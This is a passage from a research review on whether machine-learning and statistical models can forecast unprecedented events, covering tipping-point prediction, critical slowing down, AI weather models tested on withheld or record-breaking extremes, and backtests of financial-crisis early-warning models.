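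The networks had never seen an extinction, so predicting one was real extrapolation, but the threshold lay only about 0.01 beyond training values that spanned 0.02. Kong and colleagues found that errors grow as the training values move away from the threshold, and that single networks can be far off even when the average of many is accurate. They also had to know which condition was drifting and measure it, and a supervisor watching for an unfamiliar banking crisis could not count on being able to do that. *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (Sisodia and Jalan, 2025) traces the method's success to the trained network's resting points, which capture the transition.

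In *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, Patel and Ott (2022) gave the network only a steadily rising clock signal instead of the measured condition. They used the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, with a drifting parameter. The system's regular oscillations became chaotic when the parameter reached about 166. In one run, the parameter rose from about 154 to 162 during training. The network predicted the change to chaos somewhat late but then reproduced the chaotic behaviour well, although it had been trained only on regular oscillations.

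In a second run the parameter moved by only about 0.1 during training, and the network predicted regular oscillations forever. Adding noise to the system fixed this, because random kicks pushed it into states near its usual path and the network could learn what happened there. A system that has been too quiet may therefore be harder to forecast than one with frequent small disturbances. (Noise helps the method in *Engression* for a similar reason.)

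Patel and Ott also tried a transition with hysteresis, where restoring the old conditions does not restore the system's old state. The reservoir computer failed on its own but succeeded when they combined it with a scientific model that was too inaccurate to be useful by itself. They suspect that learning what follows a tipping point from earlier data alone will usually work only for transitions without hysteresis. That would exclude many of the worst cases, since hysteresis makes a collapse hard to undo.

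### Tests from 2026

*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on the same task. For three simulated systems, the study trained 50 transformers and 50 reservoir computers on healthy behaviour, then raised the drifting condition until the network's imitation of the system collapsed or the search range ran out. The reservoir computers' imitations collapsed every time, close to the true threshold. The standard transformers' imitations collapsed in 38% of runs on the food chain and almost never on the other two systems. When they did collapse on the food chain, the average K was about 1.15, an error more than seven times the width of the training range. Both kinds of network had forecast the healthy system well, so accuracy in normal conditions did not indicate which would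 predict the collapse.

Grebogi and Lai also worked on the 2020 study, and they reused its settings for the reservoir computers, so a test by another group would be welcome. The result also doesn't rule out transformers in general. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer called TipPFN, trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks, many from systems approaching a bifurcation. TipPFN estimates how close a system is to its threshold, either from current measurements alone or with earlier runs of the same system as examples, such as one that tipped and one that did not.

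Sevinchan and colleagues tested TipPFN and its rivals on 15 datasets. Averaging their AUCs within four groups shows where the methods work:

| Test data | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples | Bury's network | Rising variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations of the trained bifurcations (3) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| More realistic simulations with slow drift (5) | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
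| Simulations tipped by rapid change (4) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Laboratory and medical data (3) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The column without examples matters most for an unprecedented crisis, because nobody has a record of the same system tipping. Without examples, TipPFN does well on slow drift, including in systems more complicated than the ones it trained on. It is no better than guessing on rapid change, which was missing from its training, or on the real data. In a simulation of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation tipped by rapid change, its AUC was 0.26, which means it usually ranked runs that would tip as safer than runs that would not.

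The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bury's network, which takes at least 500 measurements as input but received 128 or fewer, stretched to fit. TipPFN also received extra variables in the simulations, some of which carried information about the drifting condition. Neither problem explains the poor results on real data, where no method identified the brain recordings that preceded epileptic seizures. The one clear success was on water-flea populations heading for extinction, where giving TipPFN two examples raised its AUC from 0.50 to 0.83.

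### Collapses without slowing down

The third row of the table reflects a limit of the theory. If conditions change faster than a system can adjust, it can tip even though its stable state never disappears. Peat soil that warms quickly may overheat and start to smoulder, while the same warming over a longer period would do no harm. A large enough shock can also knock a system out of a stable state. In the normal form, r stays at 1 and something pushes x below −1, so recovery doesn't slow beforehand and there is nothing to detect.

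One approach is to train on these cases too. In *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), a neural network could predict tipping in simulations of the Atlantic circulation where slow drift, rapid change and noise act together. Du Plessis and colleagues describe another approach for rapid change, calculating how far the system is from the boundary beyond which it will not return. This requires a reliable model of the system and a forecast of the conditions it will face. Both approaches can work, but they lose the main advantage of using slowing down as a warning sign, which is that the forecaster doesn't need to know the mechanism in advance.

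### The selection objection

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, warned that researchers who collect famous collapses and look for slowing down before them risk a mistake similar to the prosecutor's fallacy, because some of the collapses may have happened by chance. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by arguing that a defendant who matches a description must be guilty because an innocent person would be very unlikely to match, even though several innocent people in a large city may match.

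Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so the population never approached a bifurcation. Chance alone caused 266 of 1,000 runs to end in collapse. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses, much more than they did across all the runs. Because its stable state pulls it back, a population can cross the threshold only through an unusual series of steps in the same direction, and such a series raises both measures.

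The ecologist John Drake replied that this might be good news, because if chance collapses also come with a signal, perhaps forecasters can use it. Boettiger and Hastings answered in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) that the same pattern precedes any large fluctuation, even in a system with only one stable state, which cannot collapse. The signal also comes very late, because the variance rises only when the population is already heading toward collapse. The typical wait for a fluctuation of size L grows like exp(L²/σ²), but the fluctuation's duration grows only like log(L/σ). Going from L = 2σ to L = 4σ makes the wait about 160,000 times longer but only doubles the duration.

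The objection does not refute the theory of slowing down, and Boettiger and Hastings point to ways around the bias. Experimenters can run many copies of a system and include every one in the analysis, as several laboratory teams have done with living populations. Analysts can also fit a model of an approaching fold bifurcation instead of looking for any upward trend. In the simulations, this method found no approaching bifurcation in any of the 266 collapsed runs. But *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same researchers, shows that variance and autocorrelation can be unreliable even when the system is approaching a bifurcation of the expected kind.

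Sevinchan and colleagues report that TipPFN detected instability two minutes before a power failure became apparent, but one blackout cannot show how often the model would raise the same alarm on an ordinary day. Comparing systems that collapsed with systems that survived is more informative. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) examined whether slowing down distinguished honey bee colonies that later collapsed from those that lived, and reports that it gave beekeepers no warning they could act on.

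### Returning diseases

Epidemics fit the theory unusually well. A disease can spread widely once each case causes more than one other on average, and crossing that threshold is a transcritical bifurcation. Below the threshold, outbreaks die out, but they do so more slowly the closer the disease is to it. If each case causes an average of 0.5 others, one imported case leads to an average of 2 cases, including itself. If each case causes 0.9 others, the average is 10.

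Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, simulated thousands of diseases, half of them approaching the threshold, and fitted a logit to eight statistics of the weekly case counts. They then applied it unchanged to real diseases. For mumps in England, it raised a national alarm around 2000, about four years before the large outbreaks of 2004 and 2005. For whooping cough in the United States, it flagged nearly all of the 37 states with a resurgence from 1990 onwards, but also between 30% and 50% of the 12 states without one. A logit refitted to the whooping cough data performed barely better than the one trained on simulations.

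The method also flagged Madagascar's 2017 plague outbreak about 30 days before it took off. Its record on dengue in Puerto Rico was mixed. It gave 18 months' warning of one strain's 2006 outbreak, after an earlier false alarm. For another strain, the alarm stayed on for about five years around a small outbreak. An alarm does not indicate how large an outbreak will be or when it will come. The method needs a run of reported cases, so it is better suited to a returning disease than to a new virus. In *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (2022), Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues noted that few studies had documented slowing down in real disease data.

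### Stock market crashes

If financial crashes were tipping points, critical slowing down should precede them, and autocorrelation should rise. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examines the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend before any of them, or before the more recent crashes in four other American and European indices.

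Variance, however, rose strongly before all four Dow Jones crashes. Guttal and colleagues think the shocks hitting the market were growing while its ability to recover stayed the same. In a simple model, stronger shocks alone produced the same combination of rising variance and flat autocorrelation, followed by a sudden drop. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* argues instead that markets do undergo critical transitions, and looks for warning signs in how the network of links within them changes.

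Guttal and colleagues partly avoided the selection problem by scanning 115 years of daily prices. They found 16 periods of strongly rising variance. They matched five to the four major crashes and four to lesser crises, and counted the other seven as false alarms. The matching was generous. One of the signals matched to the 1929 crash had ended more than two years earlier. With a one-year warning window it would be another false alarm, leaving eight correct signals out of 16. The signal before the 2000 crash had been on for more than four years when the crash came, so an investor who sold when it appeared would have missed most of the boom.

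## Experiments on weather extremes missing from the training data

Weather researchers can remove every severe storm from a model's training data, retrain the model from scratch, and check whether it forecasts severe storms that really happened. The control is an otherwise identical model trained with those storms included, so any consistent difference between the two models comes from the missing examples.

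AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, usually ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, and they forecast further ahead by using each prediction as the next input. Physics-based models instead solve equations for how air moves. AI models now often forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models do, and once trained they run at least 10,000 times faster.

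### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is normally about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa) and falls lower in stronger storms. From the 1979–2015 data, they removed every global snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, where 5 is the strongest, and a quarter of the training data.

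For comparison, they also trained FourCastNet on the full data, on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept, and on two versions that left out strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of the five datasets, each starting from different random weights. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four high-end processors.

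Sun and colleagues tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. The winds of one of them, Hurricane Lee in 2023, strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. They forecast Lee from 51 slightly different starting states with each model. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms reached Category 5, about a day late. In every forecast from the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

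The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms did reasonably well for that day, then nearly stopped intensifying the storm. When the forecasts began a day after that point, the models weakened a storm that was getting stronger, as if pulling it back towards the intensities in their training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

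A forecasting centre's usual checks, such as comparing average scores, would not have revealed the problem. The models trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Sun and colleagues ruled out some explanations. Models trained without a random quarter of the data did as well as models trained on all of it, so the amount of data was not the cause. Low pressure was not new to the models either, because the training data still included many winter storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. But temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, while heat released by condensing water drives tropical ones, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Near the storm's centre, the forecasts did not match the balance between pressure and wind that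 holds in real cyclones, but models with full training data did no better, so a failure to learn this balance doesn't explain the difference.

The models whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean did much better. They intensified every storm tested in that ocean and took many of them well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, models trained without strong storms from that ocean were about as good as those with full training. FourCastNet therefore failed on Category 5 storms when they were stronger than any in its training data, but partly succeeded when they were new only to one ocean and it could draw on storms elsewhere that worked the same way.

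This evidence is about as clean as any on the subject, although it covers only one fairly old model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they did not test that. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler precedent from 2019, in which a neural network could reproduce the behaviour of the Lorenz equations almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very badly on any part that the researchers had removed from training.

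### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Retraining is expensive, and there is a cheaper test, which is to wait for the weather to break records after a model's training data end. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, did this on a global scale. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. The year 2020 produced 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. (A single heatwave can account for a great many of these, since each cell counts separately at each time.)

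Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and versions of the first two adapted for day-to-day forecasting, with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all five at almost every forecast range, and the gap was largest in forecasts for the next few days.

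The AI forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if softly capped near the most extreme value in their training data, while the equations in HRES have no such limit. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement among several of them would be weak evidence that a forecast is right.

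### The forecaster's dilemma

If a city judges its forecasters only on the days when a disaster happened, their best strategy is to predict a disaster every day, because nobody counts the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. When a test selects cases by their outcome, forecasters score better by exaggerating the risk than by reporting it honestly.

Such a test is also unfair to forecasts of the average, as the earlier example of days above 43°C showed. Most single-forecast AI models produce averages of this kind, because developers train them to minimize squared error. The shortfall also grows with the margin of the record. Say tomorrow's high follows a normal distribution with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The ideal forecast by this measure is 38°C. Over many such days, it does as follows:

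| Days included in the test | Average high on those days | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 38.0°C | 0.0°C |
| Above 40°C (any record) | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 44.6°C | 6.6°C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, even though the forecast is perfect and has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that outcomes above a threshold always have a higher average than all possible outcomes, and that raising the threshold never lowers that average. Real tests mix many forecast situations, so the growth may be less regular, but the pattern that Zhang and colleagues attributed to a cap would still appear without one.

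To address the dilemma, they added other checks. In one, they compared HRES with the adapted GraphCast only on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that HRES and the AI models forecast different things. HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, which can reach extremes, while the AI forecasts are averages over possible outcomes. This would help explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors. A single simulation picked at random from the same range of outcomes would fall just as far short of the records on average, and its randomness would add to the error.

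Some of HRES's lead probably came from the choice of data to treat as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analyses, the estimates of current weather from which HRES starts. This is standard practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same data. These are the typical errors (root mean square) of two-day forecasts on the heat records in ERA5:

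| | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against ECMWF's analyses |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C |

The forecasts and events are the same in both columns, but the best-performing model differs. The same happened with cold records. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records with either dataset, so that part of the original finding is more robust. However, HRES forecast about 4,400 wind records while ERA5 contained about 2,700, and a test restricted to observed records favours a model that predicts too many.

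### Forecasting a range of outcomes

The newest AI models avoid the problem of averages by producing an ensemble, a set of several dozen forecasts for the same day. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Researchers can score that probability on all days, so a model can no longer improve its score by exaggerating.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. In forecasts of record heat made three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than any member of the physics ensemble forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its temperature record, the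 temperature was higher than any member of the physics ensemble had forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed.

Part of that gap arises because physics ensembles are known to be too narrow near the ground in many cases. A standard statistical correction fitted to the physics ensemble's earlier forecasts reduced its complete misses to 9–16% and improved its Brier score by 14%. The AI ensembles still had better Brier scores after the correction.

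The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses each showed more than 600,000 heat records in 2022, but only about 317,000 appeared in both. The AI ensembles' advantage was inconsistent when measured against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles again did better, but by smaller margins. About half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, while 62–63% were hotter than every forecast from the physics ensemble.

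Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on forecasts of heat, cold and wind two to ten days ahead, using a score that combines the probability of a record with its size. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble at the old heat record. At two standard deviations above the old record (based on how much a month's highest temperature varies from year to year), they scored 55–62% better. The AI models' advantage appears to grow as the heat becomes more extreme.

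The details make this much less impressive. Only 28 cases in the year went that far beyond a heat record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred, so the AI models gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms, which is a real skill but applies to days when nothing unprecedented happened. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's.

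For wind, three of the AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble at the record boundary, but the fourth and smallest, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse two days ahead. Two of the three that did better lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

### Better cyclone tracks, weak winds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) returned to tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, testing the newer models on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength, from 2021 to 2023 and in 2025. Of the 2025 storms, 41 had enough forecast tracks for a comparison. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of those 41 storms.

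The AI models' peak winds were still too weak, except late in the forecasts, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analyses. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect the training data are part of the cause. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the winds in the AI forecasts resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on ECMWF's sharper analyses. The models did learn that deeper lows bring stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses.

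Accurate track forecasts are weak evidence that a model can predict unseen extremes, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds are not rare. FourCastNet still tracked Category 5 storms well when trained without any strong storms, but it got their intensity wrong. Newer models also remain weakest on intensity, although most storms in the 2026 test were probably no stronger than those in the models' training data.

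### New to a place but not to the model

The October 2026 papers show that AI ensembles are often the better tool for forecasting local heat records. None of the studies withheld extremes from the training data and retrained the models, so they do not show that AI models can forecast weather unlike anything they were trained on. The records are also only local. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London but is ordinary in a Baghdad summer, and a global model trains on data from both. Sun and colleagues point out that AI weather models often scale each variable by its worldwide average and spread, so a local record need not be an unusual value in the model's input.

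In April 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the heaviest in the training data for its region. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that the researchers who studied the case attribute this success to similar weather systems elsewhere in the training data, an effect they call "translocation". The explanation fits the FourCastNet experiment, in which training on strong Atlantic storms helped the model forecast Pacific ones, but training on strong winter storms did not help it forecast tropical ones. Forecasting a locally unprecedented extreme seems to depend on whether the training data contain the same process at the same strength somewhere.

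Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they recommend experiments that remove extremes from the training data. Of the 73 studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, only a handful deal with record-breaking events, and nearly all of those use models that forecast averages. The review, which leaves out preprints, concludes that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking events. The newer ensembles give good reason to doubt that conclusion for local heat. It is still unknown whether a modern ensemble trained only on weak storms could forecast a Category 5 storm. The obvious way to find out would be to retrain one without strong storms.

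### A generator that reached beyond its training storms

Another withholding experiment gave a more hopeful result, but on an easier task. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of a rainstorm in southeast Texas and generates many ways it could continue. They trained it on hourly rainfall after removing the 96 stretches of storm with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

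StormGen then produced 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak. This share did not fall systematically as storms became more severe, so StormGen showed no sign of FourCastNet's barrier at the edge of the training data.

For Harvey, Tsao and colleagues gave StormGen a single hour of rainfall and generated 64 continuations. The median continuation put 268 mm of rain on two Houston watersheds over the next 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. The reference figure was within the range of the continuations, but StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet. FourCastNet underestimated instead, which is more dangerous.

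The researchers gave StormGen a storm's opening hours and told it to generate an extreme storm, using a description drawn from the training data. A warning system would not get that instruction. The experiment therefore showed that StormGen could generate what an unseen extreme might look like when asked, but it did not test whether the model could tell that an ordinary-looking shower was about to become Harvey. This makes StormGen useful for testing flood defences, but Tsao and colleagues say that its output needs calibration before it is used to estimate how often such storms occur. The researchers also chose which storms to withhold by their combination of properties, so a withheld storm's duration or peak may not have been new on its own.

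### What weather has that social crises lack

Even these mixed results come from a field with unusually plentiful data. FourCastNet's full training set holds about 54,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, each with 20 variables at about a million points. The bank warning model described earlier used ten indicators and 22 crises. As long as the strong storms stayed in, deleting a quarter of the weather data made almost no difference. A crisis researcher who withheld the worst quarter of 22 cases would have little left to learn from.

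The same equations also describe the atmosphere over every ocean, and forecasting a hurricane does not change its course. What a model learns from storms in one ocean can therefore apply in another. Researchers can also fill gaps in the record by using physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any observed. Both Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such storms to the training data. Beucler and colleagues note that AI weather models already depend on physics-based ones for their data, starting conditions and benchmarks. No comparable equations exist for bank runs or civil wars, so a simulated crisis can only be as good as its designer's assumptions about how people behave.

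Weather forecasts also cover days rather than years. In the FourCastNet test, the storm already existed when the forecast began, and the model only had to predict how strong it would become. A supervisor who needs two years' warning of a banking crisis has to forecast it when it may not have started yet.

Finally, weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Van Velthoven and colleagues could check forecasts at 710 times in less than a year, each time across all land outside Antarctica. A warning system that issues one forecast a quarter would need more than 170 years to issue 710.

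## Financial-crisis models tested on past data

There have been too few financial crises for experiments like those on hurricanes. Economists instead fit a model to the crises before some date and check whether it would have warned of the next one. They disagree about how well this works, in large part because they set up the test differently.

### Early tests on the Asian crisis and 2008

In July 1997 Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate, and within months several neighbouring currencies had collapsed too. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how much three models proposed before 1997 would have helped someone using them in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third, based on whether indicators pass danger thresholds, was somewhat informative but not reliable.

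In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2012) looked for factors, measured in 2006 or earlier, that explained which of 107 countries the crisis hit hardest. They judged the damage by growth, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates, and tested more than 60 possible causes. Most of the commonly blamed causes had no detectable link to the damage. An early-warning system has the harder task of also predicting when a crisis will strike, so Rose and Spiegel were sceptical of such systems.

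Frankel and Saravelos (2012) were more hopeful in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?* They chose their indicators from a review of more than 80 earlier papers to keep hindsight about 2008 from guiding the choice. Countries whose central banks held large foreign-currency reserves in 2007 did better in the crisis, as the older papers would have suggested. Frankel and Saravelos think they found more than Rose and Spiegel partly because they measured the damage from late 2008 to early 2009 instead of by calendar year.

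These results are decent evidence that an old indicator still mattered in a new crisis. But because both studies compared countries within a single crisis, they don't show that anyone could have raised an alarm in time. A country with low reserves in 2007 may well have had low reserves in 2003, when no crisis occurred.

### A near-perfect fit that failed out of sample

Beutel and colleagues also tested timing. They ran five methods on the same 15 economies and 22 crises: their logit, a single decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbours (which finds the most similar past quarters and counts how many preceded a crisis) and a support vector machine (which draws a curved boundary between pre-crisis and quiet quarters).

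Their main score was relative usefulness, a close relative of Holopainen and Sarlin's usefulness score:

U = 1 − [μ × miss rate + (1 − μ) × false-alarm rate] / min(μ, 1 − μ)

Here μ is the weight on misses, and the denominator is the loss from always or never signalling, whichever is lower. A perfect model scores 1, and a score of 0 or less means the model is no better than those two strategies. With μ at 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the recursive test, the logit missed 25% of pre-crisis quarters and wrongly flagged 14.5% of quiet ones, so it scored 0.605.

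Beutel and colleagues ran that test from the third quarter of 2005 to 2016, with four sets of indicators:

| Method | In-sample, all indicators | Out-of-sample, credit and asset prices | Out-of-sample, domestic economy | Out-of-sample, external | Out-of-sample, all indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 | 0.368 | −0.236 | 0.438 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.201 | −0.605 | 0.390 | 0.126 |
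| k-nearest neighbours | 0.955 | 0.247 | −0.087 | 0.293 | −0.062 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.246 | −0.274 | 0.117 | −0.003 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | 0.243 | −0.082 | 0.060 | −0.186 |

With all ten indicators, the random forest fitted its training data almost perfectly, catching all 171 pre-crisis quarters and wrongly flagging only 16 quiet ones. Out of sample, it caught 10 of 60 pre-crisis quarters and raised 41 false alarms. About 20% of its alarms were right, which matches the share of pre-crisis quarters in the test, so the quarters it flagged were no more likely than average to be pre-crisis. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.199. A constant forecast of 7.5%, the share of pre-crisis quarters before the test began, would have scored about 0.175.

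The near-perfect fit should have raised suspicions of overfitting. Suppose the true risk of a crisis is 80% in half of all cases and 20% in the other half. Someone who knows these probabilities and signals whenever the risk is above 50% still misses 20% of crises and wrongly flags 20% of quiet periods. The best achievable usefulness is then 0.6, so a model that scores 0.99 on past data must have fitted chance patterns in that data. Beutel and colleagues cite a simulation by Boissay, Collard and Smets in which signals based on the true probabilities still missed about a third of crises, and a logit model did nearly as well.

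The logit still led when Beutel and colleagues changed the test. With all indicators, its usefulness was 0.514 when misses weighed slightly more than false alarms, 0.485 when growth rates replaced gaps from trend, and 0.527 with a different list of crisis dates. No other method came close in these tests. Dropping the 1970s cut the logit's score to 0.505, so including crises from a very different financial system seems to have improved its predictions.

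Beutel and colleagues also ran a cruder test that is more relevant to unseen crises. They fitted the logit once, on data up to mid-2005, and never updated it. It caught 47 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters with 22 false alarms, slightly better than the version they refitted every quarter. Weights learned from the crises of the 1970s to the early 2000s were therefore enough to flag most of the build-up to 2008.

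The reverse worked much less well. A logit fitted only to data from mid-2005 onwards, and applied to the earlier decades, caught 72 of 111 pre-crisis quarters but raised 514 false alarms. A model fitted to a single wave of crises thus predicted the others poorly, although the comparison is a bit unfair because the model was fitted to about a sixth of the data, in which pre-crisis quarters were unusually common.

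The logit's success is limited evidence for two reasons. The test period contains only nine crises, eight of which began between mid-2007 and early 2009, so this is close to a test on one event. The list of crises, which excludes those of purely foreign origin, also has no German crisis in 2007 or 2008, although other researchers date one from the second quarter of 2007 and German supervisors would have wanted a warning of it.

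### Studies that favour machine learning

Holopainen and Sarlin had used the same test period and reached the opposite conclusion, with most machine-learning methods beating the logit. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which is plausible, though they are a party to the dispute. More than 95% of the pre-crisis quarters in Holopainen and Sarlin's data fell inside the test period, so their first models were trained on only a few such quarters, and the ranking could depend on which ones. In the later study, nearly 60% of the pre-crisis quarters were available for training from the start.

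In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) used data that went much further back, with yearly observations for 17 countries from 1870 to 2016 and 90 crises. They tried to identify the two years before each crisis from 12 indicators. These included credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (long-term interest rates minus short-term ones), each measured both within the country and across the other countries.

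Their best model was extremely randomised trees, a variant of the random forest that picks its split points partly at random. In cross-validation its AUC was 0.870, compared with 0.822 for the logit. When both models are set to catch 80% of pre-crisis years, the trees wrongly flag 18% of quiet years and the logit 31%. At the dataset's base rate, roughly 27% of the trees' alarms would be right, against 18% of the logit's.

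The trees completely missed six of the 49 crises that remained after exclusions. Bluwstein and colleagues trace Sweden's crisis of 1878 to losses on railways, Britain's in 1890 to one bank's exposure to Argentina, and Britain's in 1974 largely to property. Spain's in 1977 followed the end of the Franco regime and the freeing of a tightly controlled banking system. The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s hit one kind of lender, and Japan's of 1997 was linked to the Asian crisis. The model had signalled danger in Japan around 1990, when some historians would date the start of the crisis. In most of these six cases, the danger was concentrated where national totals don't show it, so the 12 indicators captured it poorly.

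### Combining 26 models

At the London School of Economics in November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. *Answering the Queen* (Fouliard, Howell and Rey, 2021) tries to predict such crises by combining 26 models, including logits, a random forest and models that central banks already used. Its favoured method weights each model by its past performance. In the simplest form, the weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the model's total past loss and η sets how fast the weights change. If η is 1 and two models have losses of 2 and 5, the one with the lower loss gets about 95% of the weight.

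The method has a mathematical guarantee that requires no assumption about what causes crises. Over a long enough run, its average loss per period will be no worse than that of the best fixed mixture of the 26 models. The guarantee is only relative, so if every model fails to predict a new kind of crisis, the combination can fail too without violating it. The method also learns slowly, because Fouliard and colleagues wanted three years' warning, and it takes that long to find out whether a forecast of no crisis was right.

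The individual models for France were fitted on data up to 2001, which included the French crisis of the early 1990s, and then used to forecast from 2002 onwards. The estimated probability of a crisis rose steeply in early 2005, three years before the French crisis of 2008. The AUC was 0.98 for France, 0.92 for Britain, 0.84 for Germany and 0.77 for Italy.

These impressive numbers come from very few events. Each country's test contains one systemic crisis, so the French AUC mostly measures whether the predicted probability was high during one three-year period. The weighting rule also mattered. Four rules gave AUCs for France of 0.70, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.98, and nobody in 2002 could have known which would do best.

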